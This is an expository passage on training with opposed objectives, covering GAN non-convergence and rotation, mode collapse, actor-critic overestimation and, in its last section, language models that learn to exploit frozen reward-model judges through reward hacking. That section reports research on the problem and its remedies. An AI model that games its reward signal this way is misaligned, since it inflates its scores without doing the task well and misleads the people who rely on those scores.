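The failures so far involve particular training methods, and a better method might avoid them. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no method can avoid them in every game. The guarantee for a single loss mainly requires that the loss is smooth and rises to infinity in every direction. Letcher constructed a game with two weights in which both losses have these properties and training still has nowhere good to end:

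L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + K and L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − K

where K = ¼( y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²) )

The terms that couple the players, xy and K, are zero-sum. The only critical point is the origin, where each player is at a strict maximum of its own loss. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 1 ± i, so gradient descent spirals outwards. Far from the origin, the sixth-power terms push the weights back inwards.

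Any training method in this game must therefore run off to infinite loss for both players, settle at the point where both losses are at a maximum, stop at a point where a player could still improve, or never settle. A single loss cannot create this situation, because a smooth loss that rises in every direction has a lowest point, but two losses can have their lowest points in different places. Letcher ran a range of existing methods on the game 1,000 times with a step size of 0.01, and every run ended in cycling.

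Even when a game has a good solution, training can fail to reach it. Letcher altered the game so that its only critical point was a strict minimum, and showed that the region from which training reaches that minimum can be made arbitrarily small. Letcher also built a strictly zero-sum game in which the existing methods almost always cycle if their steps are small enough.

So no quantity can measure progress in all such games the way the falling loss does in ordinary training. Letcher and colleagues point out that, in practice, a GAN's losses are a poor guide to the quality of its images.

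The theorem shows that there are games in which training fails to converge, but not how common they are. Letcher left open whether such games arise in practice, for example in GANs or in systems of several learning agents. Games with millions of weights might contain good solutions that attract training from almost any starting point.

### Rotation in GANs trained on real data

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, had explained why even a stable solution can be hard to reach. A step of size h multiplies a displacement by 1 + h(a + bi), where a + bi is an eigenvalue with a negative real part. The displacement shrinks only if

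h < 2|a| / (a² + b²)

For an eigenvalue of −1, training converges with any step size below 2. For −1 ± 10i, the step size must be below about 0.02, a hundred times smaller, so training becomes very slow. Mescheder and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a small GAN that had learned to produce points in eight tight clusters. Near the solution, most of the eigenvalues lay very close to the imaginary axis, where convergence requires very small steps.

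That left open whether rotation occurs with real images. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for it in two kinds of GAN. One used the altered generator loss. The other was WGAN-GP, whose discriminator gives a score instead of a probability and is penalised if the score changes too steeply or too gently as the input varies. They trained both on a mixture of two bell curves, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

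Computing a full Jacobian for a large network takes a great deal of computation, so Berard and colleagues introduced a measure that needs less, the path-angle. They drew a straight line through the space of weights, from the random starting point to the best weights found in training (the end point) and a little beyond. They then computed the cosine of the angle between the update field and the line at points along it. If the end point simply attracts the weights, the cosine is near 1 on the way there and flips to −1 just past it. If the weights only circle the end point, the field is at right angles to the line for most of its length, and the cosine is near 0. Close to the end point, the cosine then rises or falls sharply, producing a bump in the graph, because the line never passes exactly through the centre of the rotation.

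Berard and colleagues found the bump for both losses on all three datasets. On the digits and photographs, it appeared together with the change of sign, so the weights were both attracted to the end point and rotating around it. Many of the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the end points also had large imaginary parts. The eigenvalues of the GAN with the altered loss clustered near the imaginary axis, while those of WGAN-GP extended further to the stable side. They suggest this may be why WGAN-GP performed slightly better.

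They then examined each network's loss with the other network held fixed. The generator was always at a saddle point. Its Hessian had at least one clearly negative eigenvalue, so changing its weights could have lowered its loss. On CIFAR-10 with the altered loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. Yet most of these end points were stable under joint training, and the generators produced good images.

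This can happen as it did in the example with unequal learning speeds, where x was stable at the top of its own hill because y responded to every move. Berard and colleagues compare the effect to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off if the saddle stood still, but fast enough rotation keeps it in the middle. Training may therefore produce a good generator without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Researchers also cannot judge whether a component is stable from its own loss alone, because its stability depends on how the other component responds.

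The measurements are good evidence that rotation occurs in practical GANs, but weaker evidence that it harms them. Some end points had eigenvalues on the unstable side and performed about as well as the stable ones. On the mixture of bell curves, plain gradient descent gave unstable results while a method designed to counter rotation did not, which is consistent with rotation being harmful. Computing every eigenvalue for the large networks would have taken too much computation, so Berard and colleagues could show that some directions rotate but not what share of them does.

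*Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) reports all the eigenvalues for one very small GAN, whose two networks have 723 weights in total. At the end of training on a mixture of clusters, many eigenvalues were real and only some were close to imaginary. Many of the eigenvectors also lay mostly within the weights of one network. So even a system with deliberately opposed losses can behave like ordinary optimization in most directions, and a test that samples only a few directions might miss the conflict.

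Researchers still use eigenvalues this way. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) applies the same test of local convergence to a modern design. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimates the eigenvalues from a lower-dimensional simplification of training, then uses them and the strength of rapid oscillations to classify each run as stable, marginally stable or unstable.

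### How training methods damp rotation

Extragradient methods take a trial step from the current weights, compute the update there, then return to the starting point and apply that update. In the game f = xy, the update at the trial point points slightly inwards, towards the solution. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 0.9901, so it shrinks by almost as much as it grows under plain descent.

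This requires two gradient calculations per step. Optimistic methods avoid the second by estimating the next gradient as twice the current one minus the previous one. Lookahead methods take k ordinary steps, then go part of the way back to where they started. The table compares the methods on f = xy, starting at distance 1 with a step size of 0.1. The Lookahead row uses k = 10 and goes back halfway.

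| Method | Gradient calculations in 100 steps | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous descent and ascent | 100 | 1.64 |
| Alternating updates | 100 | Between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 200 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 100 | 0.61 |
| Lookahead | 100 | 0.35 |

Lookahead works because the midpoint between two places on a circle lies inside the circle. The best time to average is after half a turn. In this game, 31 steps rotate the weights about 177 degrees and leave them 1.17 from the solution, and the midpoint between there and the start is 0.09 from the solution. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates the speed of rotation from the Jacobian's eigenvalues, then uses it to choose how many steps to take and how far to go back. The paper also shows that, for f = xy with small steps, Lookahead converges only if the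 weights keep less than a fraction 1 − 1/k of the distance moved in k steps.

On artificial games with 100 dimensions, Sanyal and colleagues' method came closer to the solution than extragradient, optimistic and ordinary Lookahead training. They left tests on GANs and on several learning agents to future work. A real network has many rotations at different speeds, so no single number of steps can produce half a turn in all of them.

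Momentum, which adds a share of earlier updates to the current one, usually speeds up ordinary training. In a purely rotational game with simultaneous updates, it cannot produce convergence because the older updates point in outdated directions. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* proposes a version that alternately adds and subtracts old gradients, so that opposite parts of the cycle cancel. Using it for the discriminator of BigGAN, a large image generator, raised the best inception score (an automatic rating of image quality and variety) across ten runs on CIFAR-10 from 9.10 to 9.25. The gain is small, but ordinary momentum of the same strength lowered the best score to 9.05 and sometimes made training fail.

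Other methods change the objectives. Consensus optimization, introduced by Mescheder and colleagues in 2017, adds a penalty on the squared length of the update field to both players' losses. In f = xy, this length is the distance from the origin, so the penalty pulls the weights straight inwards. A penalty of strength γ changes the eigenvalues from ±i to −γ ± i. In the experiment with eight clusters, consensus optimization moved the eigenvalues away from the imaginary axis and the generator converged smoothly, while plain training jumped from cluster to cluster. However, the update field is also zero at maxima, and Letcher notes that too strong a pull can make training settle at one. Letcher and colleagues designed an alternative correction that uses only the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian and chooses its direction to avoid unstable points.

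A gradient penalty acts on the discriminator alone. It charges the discriminator for having scores that change steeply around the data, and so supplies the missing reason to become flat. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty is γψ²/2, and Mescheder and colleagues derived the eigenvalues

−γ/2 ± √( γ²/4 − 1/4 )

for the usual GAN loss. Without a penalty, these are ±0.5i. At γ = 0.6 they are −0.3 ± 0.4i, so the weights spiral inwards, and at γ = 1 both are −0.5 and the rotation is gone. A stronger penalty can slow training down again: at γ = 2 the eigenvalues are −0.13 and −1.87, and the first of these means a slow approach. Adding random noise to the real and fake data has a similar effect, also with a critical strength at which rotation stops.

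Mescheder and colleagues proved that a penalty of this kind also makes larger GANs converge if the generator can match the data exactly, training starts close enough to a solution and some technical conditions hold. They used the penalty to train generators on photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet categories and on 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images of faces. Their analysis also predicts that WGAN-GP, whose penalty does not push the slope towards zero, will fail to converge on the Dirac-GAN, but other researchers have used WGAN-GP successfully on real images. A method that fails to converge on a two-weight model can therefore still be useful.

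The penalty can also remove the rotation without removing the conflict. In the Dirac-GAN with γ above 1, the weights approach the solution without turning, as they would with a single loss. The cross-effects between the two networks are still −½ and +½, the same as without the penalty, and the generator still lowers its loss by raising the discriminator's. A researcher who looked only for imaginary eigenvalues would therefore miss the conflict, which still appears in the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian.

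## Mode collapse: a generator that covers only part of the data

A GAN can stop circling and still fail at its task, because the generator may produce only some of the kinds of example in the data. Researchers call each kind a mode, after the peaks in the data's probability distribution. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, distinguish mode collapse from mode dropping, although they mostly use the terms interchangeably. Mode collapse is a lack of variety. In the extreme case, the generator produces a single image, such as the same handwritten 7, whatever random numbers it receives. Mode dropping is the absence of whole kinds of example from outputs that may otherwise vary a good deal, as when a generator trained on handwritten digits draws varied and convincing digits but never a 4. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse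 is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, many of the images may share a colour scheme or show the same dog from different angles.

### Why the order of play matters

Suppose the data form eight equal clusters and the discriminator stays fixed while the generator learns. The generator's loss scores each output separately and doesn't reward variety, so the generator minimizes it by turning every input into the output that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. If the discriminator rates seven clusters 0.50 and the eighth 0.51, the loss is lowest when every output falls in the eighth.

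Now let the discriminator respond. Its best response to a fixed generator is

D(x) = data density at x / (data density at x + generator density at x)

If a generator puts all its samples into one of the eight clusters and matches that cluster's shape, its density there is eight times the data's. D therefore falls to 1/9 in that cluster and rises to 1 in the other seven. The generator's best response is to jump to one of those seven, and the process repeats.

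Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) saw this happen in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* when they trained a small GAN on eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator never settled. It moved from cluster to cluster, putting significant probability on only one at a time, which made the rotation of the weights visible in the outputs.

The generator would do better to take the discriminator's response into account before moving. If it covers k of the eight clusters equally and the discriminator then responds optimally, the GAN's score is

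V = (k/8) log(k/(k + 8)) + log(8/(k + 8))

This is −0.39 for one cluster, −0.95 for four and −1.39 for all eight. The generator is trained to lower V, so each extra cluster helps. Goodfellow describes collapse in terms of the order of optimization. Minimizing over generators the maximum over discriminators gives the full data distribution, but reversing the order, so that the minimum over generators is maximized over discriminators, gives collapse. Gradient descent on both networks does not clearly favour either order, and Goodfellow suggests that it often behaves like the second. He doubts that the choice of cost function causes collapse, because GANs also collapse when they approximate a cost that heavily penalizes missing modes.

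Metz and colleagues' remedy, unrolling, brings training closer to the better order. Before each generator update, the computer simulates several steps of discriminator training and works out how a change in the generator would alter them. The generator's gradient then includes the discriminator's likely reaction. With ten simulated steps, the generator spread over all eight clusters. Metz and colleagues also tested unrolling on a dataset now known as Stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 kinds of image. Ten simulated steps raised the average number of kinds produced from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half the generator's size.

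### One boundary for every sample

Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) proved in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* that a generator can also get stuck when the discriminator always responds optimally. The original convergence proof for GANs assumes that probability can shift directly from one kind of image to another. Training instead moves individual samples, and a sample moving between two kinds passes through a region with no real data, where the discriminator can easily identify it as fake.

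In a simple example, the data are two numbers, 5 and 10, and the generator produces 0 and 1. The discriminator can separate real from fake with one boundary at 3. The generator can cross that boundary by moving both fakes to 4. The discriminator then shifts the boundary to 4.5, the generator moves both fakes past it, and eventually both fakes sit at 5 without either having been pushed towards 10.

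Sun and colleagues calculated the loss for every arrangement of two real and two generated points, assuming the best possible discriminator. The middle column below gives their results for the classic GAN loss, on the scale of V. The right column gives their results for a paired loss, which scores each generated point against a particular real one.

| Position of the two fakes | Classic loss | Paired loss |
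|---|---|---|
| One on each real point | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.95 | −0.35 |
| One on the real point it is paired with, the other on neither | −0.69 | −0.35 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |

With the classic loss, moving a generated point from 5 to 10 raises the loss from −0.95 to −0.69 as soon as the point leaves 5, and the loss falls to −1.39 only when the point reaches 10. The collapsed arrangement is therefore a strict local minimum. With n real and n generated points, every arrangement that places the generated points on real points but leaves at least one real point uncovered is such a minimum, and there are nⁿ − n! of them. For eight points, that is 16,736,896 bad minima, compared with 40,320 arrangements that cover every real point.

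With the paired loss, the spare fake can leave 5 without raising the loss, which stays at −0.35 until the fake reaches 10. Sun and colleagues proved that, for any number of distinct data points, every arrangement has a path to a perfect one along which the loss never rises. But gradient descent may not find such a path. In this example the path is mostly flat, and on the flat parts an optimal discriminator would give the generator no slope to follow.

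### R3GAN: a paired loss with two penalties

Huang and colleagues built an image generator, R3GAN, around the paired loss, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced in 2018. Let s be the discriminator's score for an image, with higher scores meaning that it is more likely to be fake, and let f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). The discriminator raises, and the generator lowers, one of these quantities:

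classic loss = average of f(s(fake)) + average of f(−s(real))
paired loss = average of f(s(fake) − s(real)) over random pairs

The classic loss compares every score with zero, so a single boundary can separate all the fakes from all the real images. The paired loss depends only on the difference between a real image's score and a fake's. Huang and colleagues describe this as keeping a boundary near each real example, so that the generator cannot do well by crowding its samples past a single boundary.

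The paired loss does not prevent rotation. On the two-weight Dirac-GAN it differs from the classic loss only by a constant, so the weights still circle the solution. Huang and colleagues therefore added two gradient penalties to the discriminator's loss:

R₁ = (γ/2) × average squared slope of s at real images
R₂ = (γ/2) × average squared slope of s at generated images

They extended Mescheder and colleagues' proof of local convergence to the paired loss and showed that either penalty is enough to ensure it. The penalty directly damps only the discriminator, but this also damps the generator because each network's updates depend on the other, provided that the discriminator can detect every departure from the data.

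They tested the combinations by training small networks on Stacked MNIST and using a digit classifier to count how many of the 1,000 kinds of image each generator produced.

| Loss | Penalties on real and generated images | Penalty on real images only |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | 1,000 kinds | Diverged |
| Classic | 693 kinds | Diverged |

In the runs that diverged, the slope of the discriminator's score at generated images exploded. Changing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The local proof does not cover this situation because, early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones. A penalty on the slope at real images then does little to restrain the discriminator around the generated ones.

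Stability and coverage are therefore separate problems. The classic loss with both penalties trained stably but missed 307 kinds of image. The paired loss with one penalty diverged, even though Sun and colleagues found no bad minima when they analyzed the paired loss. The exact numbers depend on the networks as well as the loss. StyleGAN2, an earlier image generator, uses the classic loss with a penalty only on real images, yet it does not diverge on Stacked MNIST and covers 940 kinds. It also relies on many engineering tricks, which Huang and colleagues removed.

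The full R3GAN, with a more modern network design, again covered all 1,000 kinds. On photographs of faces, its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images, was 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 (lower is better). But a good FID doesn't rule out a loss of coverage. On CIFAR-10, the GAN StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a lower recall (0.47 against 0.57), which measures how much of the real data's variety a generator reproduces.

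R3GAN's loss does not stabilize every network. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the paired loss and both penalties to standard transformers, the design behind most large language models. Training diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried, with FIDs above 170. They attribute this to a GAN's loss constraining the collection of images as a whole but not which random input produces which image, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good assignments. Adding a penalty on the distance between each input and its output lowered the FID to about 54 in equally short runs. With longer training, a larger model and further refinements, it fell to 2.38.

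### Adversarial losses in current image and video models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the leading way to generate images, as Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, often dozens, each of which requires a full run of a large network. Distillation trains a student model to generate images in one or a few steps, and this is now a major use of adversarial losses. A discriminator compares the student's images with real ones or with those of the slower teacher. Stand-alone GANs are still competitive at one-step generation. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet.

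Video models benefit especially because each diffusion step takes so much computation. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, turned a diffusion model into a GAN with about 16 billion weights that generates two seconds of high-definition video in one step. Without an approximate version of the R₁ penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator's output was plain colour. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, adopted R3GAN's loss for a later model that streams video in real time, because it had been more stable in preliminary experiments. Oganov, Bykov and colleagues (2025), in *GAS*, use the same loss to train a faster sampling procedure for existing diffusion models. *AAD-1* (2026), another one-step video method, adds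 a warm-up phase because a discriminator gives little useful guidance when the first outputs are too far from real video.

Whether these systems lose variety depends partly on how much the input determines the output. *SeedVR2* (2025), which restores damaged video, reports no mode collapse and attributes this partly to its input. The damaged video already determines much of the output, far more than a short text prompt would.

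In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of variety by giving models repeated attempts at the same prompt. Suppose model A succeeds half the time on every prompt, while model B always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest. Both score 50 per cent with one attempt, but with four attempts A solves 94 per cent of the prompts and B still solves 50. They compared five publicly available students with their teachers on four benchmarks. Every student scored higher than its teacher on a single attempt, but the teacher overtook it within 256 attempts in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved the same student, which was trained without a discriminator to shorten its teacher's path from noise to image.

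Those models differ in many ways, so Wang and colleagues also used different losses to distill one teacher into students of the same design. At the end of training, the student with an adversarial loss did better than the teacher with up to 16 attempts but worse with 32 and 64, and its images for each prompt were less varied than the teacher's. A student trained only to predict the teacher's average direction of movement from noise to image stayed ahead throughout. This is good evidence that adversarial distillation still makes the output less varied, at least for that teacher.

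*Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) traces the problem partly to the noise that some methods add to images before passing them to the discriminator. With very little noise, the discriminator overfits and the generator collapses onto a few modes. Too much noise makes real and generated images look alike, so the discriminator gives the generator no useful training signal.

Much of this loss occurs within a prompt. A model may draw both dogs and cats on request but give nearly the same dog each time. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this failure from dropping modes of the whole dataset. The loss may also be easy to reverse. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) traces most of it to the first step of the distilled model, or student. Training a small addition to that step, with the rest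 of the student frozen, made one model's images more varied than those of its 28-step teacher.

### Lost variety without opposed parts

A trained model can lose variety without further training. Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. Wang and colleagues tried three strengths of guidance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A strength of 7 gave the best results on a single attempt, but 3.5 did better than 7 after a few attempts, and eventually 1, which adds no exaggeration, did too. All three used the same weights, so conflict between learning components can't explain the different results.

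Distribution matching, another way of distilling diffusion models, can narrow the output without a discriminator. It pushes the student's images in the direction that reduces

log(student density / teacher density)

Suppose a student covers only one of eight equally likely, well-separated clusters, with the right shape. Its density is eight times the teacher's throughout that cluster, so the log of the ratio between them is log 8 everywhere in it. The gradient of a constant is zero, so training doesn't move the student's images. The seven missing clusters provide no correction either, because it would have to be computed on images the student doesn't produce. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) gives this missing gradient as the reason students trained this way fail to recover dropped modes.

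Distribution matching needs a second network to estimate the slope of the student's log density. Mao and colleagues explain that this network is trained to remove noise accurately from the student's images. It is more like a critic than a discriminator, because its loss does not reward the student's failures. Yet in Wang and colleagues' tests, a video model trained only by distribution matching did better than its teacher with few attempts, but soon fell behind as the number of attempts grew. BYOL-type training can also collapse without opposed objectives, by producing constant outputs.

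Adding an opponent can even increase variety. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) found that a discriminator sometimes broadened the output of a student trained by distribution matching, though it notes that apparent gains in diversity can come with worse images. R3GAN's two networks also have opposed objectives, and its generator covered all 1,000 kinds of image. The variety of a generator's output is therefore only weak evidence of whether there was conflict in its training.

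The jumps in Metz and colleagues' eight-cluster experiment are a more specific sign of conflict, because they occur when the discriminator's response makes each new cluster a bad choice soon after the generator reaches it. If researchers froze the discriminator, the generator should settle on one output. A test for conflict should therefore examine both how varied the output is and how each part responds to the other, as the duality gap does.

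## Actor and critic: a policy that gains from its judge's errors

An actor is trained to choose actions that its critic predicts will do well, and a prediction can be high because the action is good or because the critic is wrong. Although the critic isn't rewarded when the actor does badly, actors often exploit their critics' errors, and language models do the same to the learned judges that score their answers.

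### How the critic learns and the actor follows

A critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and then keeps to its current policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, often 0.99. The critic does not wait for the whole total to come in. After each step it moves its estimate towards a target that includes its own next prediction:

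target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action the actor would take there. This use of one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

The actor learns from the slopes of Q. If slightly more force at a robot's knee would raise the prediction, training changes the actor's weights so that it applies more force.

### How random error becomes bias

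Suppose an agent has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the critic's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because it belongs to the action the critic overrates most. That average is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

When all the actions are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the actor picks. But if we add an eleventh action that is truly worth 1, and the critic rates it correctly, an actor that follows the highest estimate will still pick one of the ten worthless actions 82 per cent of the time.

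More data helps, though slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound for a simple problem with k equally good actions, whose rewards vary randomly with standard deviation σ. After n episodes the overestimate is at least of the order of

σ √(k log k) / √n

The k actions share n episodes, so each estimate has an error of about σ√(k/n), and the largest of the k errors is bigger by a factor of roughly √(log k). Four times as much data only halves these errors. Neural networks add further errors, because an update on one small batch of experience does not guarantee accurate estimates outside that batch.

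Bootstrapping then passes the error backwards. Let every situation lead to another one with ten worthless actions and the same noise. The first target should be 0, but it averages 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52. Once the critic has learned this, its estimates for that situation centre on 1.52, the highest of them averages 3.06, and the target one step further back is 3.03. If fresh noise arises at every step, the bias b stops growing only when

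b = 0.99 × (b + 1.54)

which gives a predicted value of about 152 in a world that contains no reward at all. With γ = 0.9 it would be 14. Real errors are correlated and partly shrink with training, so this is an extreme case.

Most actors climb the slope of the critic's estimate rather than compare a list of actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this also produces overestimation. From the same policy, an actor could take a small step up the critic's slope or a small step up the slope of the true value. The first step raises the critic's estimate at least as much as the second does, and raises the true value at most as much. So unless the critic underestimates the policy reached by the second step, it must rate the policy reached by the first, which the actor adopts, at or above its true value.

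A critic's errors can reinforce themselves, because a critic that overrates a poor action trains the actor to repeat it. Pfau and Vinyals add that the actor may then never explore enough to collect the experience that would correct the critic.

### Two critics and the lower estimate

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the bias in DDPG, a leading actor-critic method of the time, on two simulated walking robots. They averaged the critic's predictions over 10,000 situations and compared this average with the discounted reward the current policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated the reward on both robots.

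Fujimoto and colleagues also studied the critic's learning separately from the actor's. DDPG takes its targets from a slowly moving copy of the critic, much as BYOL does with its online network. They varied the speed of this copy. With the policy held fixed, the critic's estimates converged at every speed. When the policy was learning from the critic, and so optimizing against its errors, fast-moving copies made the estimates diverge wildly.

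One remedy is to let a second critic evaluate the chosen action. If its errors are independent, it rates the winner of the ten-action contest at 0 on average, which is correct. But two critics that learn from the same stored experience make some of the same mistakes, and this method reduced the overestimation without removing it. The method that Fujimoto and colleagues settled on, TD3, takes the lower of the two estimates:

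target = r + γ × min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, and adds a little noise to a′ so that a narrow spike in the estimates has less effect. The table shows the average reward near the end of a million training steps, over ten runs on each of four simulated robots.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
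| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Two actors and critics, each critic evaluating the other's actor | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

Removing the minimum cost the four-legged Ant four-fifths of its reward, while HalfCheetah did slightly better without it.

Taking the minimum of two critics' ratings gives about the right value when the actor is exploiting errors, but is too pessimistic otherwise. In the ten-action example, the first critic rates the chosen action at 1.54 on average and an independent second critic rates it at 0. The lower of the two ratings averages −0.05, so nearly all the bias is gone. If the actor chose an action for some unrelated reason, both critics would be right about it on average, but the lower rating would average −0.56. The minimum also does not correct errors that both critics share.

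Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation far preferable, because the actor avoids underrated actions, so errors in their estimated values tend not to spread through the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a similar reason: underestimation may slow improvement, but overestimation pushes the actor towards actions whose value is illusory. Optimism can also help, though, because an agent that overrates an untried action will try it and learn its real value, whereas it may never try a good action that it underrates. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) found that each bias helped in some environments.

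### What has changed since TD3

The minimum became standard, and later work has questioned how often it is needed. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested 64 designs on 14 simulated tasks. All were versions of soft actor-critic, another widely used method. Some of the designs used a general form of pessimism:

estimate = average of the critics − β × their standard deviation

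With two critics and β = 1, this equals the minimum of their estimates. Layer normalization, a generic technique that rescales the activity inside each layer of a network, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. In networks with this kind of stabilization, adding pessimism often lowered performance. Using the minimum improved performance in walking tasks but seriously harmed it in tasks that involved handling objects.

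Overestimation was still the measurement most closely associated with low reward on both sets of tasks, except on the hardest tasks, which involved a simulated dog. On those, the size of the critic's gradients was the better predictor.

Work on humanoid robots supports the same conclusion. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a fast version of TD3 without layer normalization and found that taking the minimum of the critics' estimates generally worked better than averaging them. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), they added layer normalization and found that averaging worked better. Their recipe trains a walking controller in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and they ran the controllers on two real humanoids.

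Other researchers have kept the pessimism but tried to apply it more precisely. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lowers the critic's target by an amount that depends on the target's uncertainty. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) returns to two estimators that supply each other's targets, in systems without a separate actor. It reports less overestimation and better overall results than the earlier Double DQN method on 57 Atari games.

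Layer normalization makes the critic's estimates less erratic, which leaves the actor fewer errors to exploit. Its success is informative because it does not make the critic resist the actor.

### Language models and frozen judges

Many tasks for language models, such as writing a story, have no answer that a program can check. Developers often train a judge for them, called a reward model, on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. The judge gives each answer a score, and training fits the scores to the rule

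probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The developers then usually freeze the judge and train the language model to raise the scores it receives. The judge does not bootstrap, so its errors do not build up through its own targets, but because it is frozen, training never corrects them either. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality does not.

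In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights in this way, once as a counsellor and once as a story writer. The judge's scores kept rising for all 200 steps, but on a separate counselling benchmark the model peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, and on a writing benchmark it fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

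The obvious response is to train the judge on its errors. Baldo and colleagues trained a new judge on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 that targeted the exploits. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and a model trained against the new judge learned mostly different exploits. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had more success by deliberately searching for weaknesses. They trained a policy to produce poor answers that a reward model scored highly, added those answers to the reward model's training data, and reported less reward hacking.

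Correction during training worked for Baldo and colleagues. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of answers with their scores and could propose one new penalty for a habit that the judge seemed to reward. The final benchmark scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5, even though the judge's scores were lower than before. However, the method can only react to habits that have already appeared. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until a penalty for it was added.

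### Judges that keep learning

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model with a frozen judge and training it with the same judge as it is updated. The judge marked answers to mathematics problems using a reference solution, and was 89 per cent accurate on a test of such marking. Even so, when it was frozen, its scores jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, just as the model's real accuracy collapsed. A Llama model with a billion weights averaged 38.5 per cent accuracy on five benchmarks before training. That average fell to 24.8 per cent after training with the frozen judge, but rose to 42.7 per cent with the updated one.

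At each step, the updated judge learned to score an answer confirmed as correct by a rule-based checker above a version that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. Its training did not reward it for the model's failures. The checker misses many correct answers, but 96 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct. Its verdicts also gave the updated judge information that the frozen judge never received, so comparing the two judges does not isolate the effect of updating. Training the model on the checker's verdicts alone reached 42.2 per cent, almost as much as training it with the updated judge.

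*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a student model that learns to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, from its text alone. The judge is an adversary, a discriminator that learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's. Ye and colleagues also tried training the discriminator first and then freezing it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far longer than the teacher's style called for. When the discriminator kept learning throughout, they saw no reward hacking in thousands of steps.

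A result in Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, helps to explain the difference. The ideal discriminator's score for an answer is, up to a constant for each prompt,

log( teacher's probability of the answer / student's probability of the answer )

If the student starts to overuse a trick, the denominator grows and the trick's score falls. A frozen discriminator keeps the old denominator, so it continues to reward the trick.

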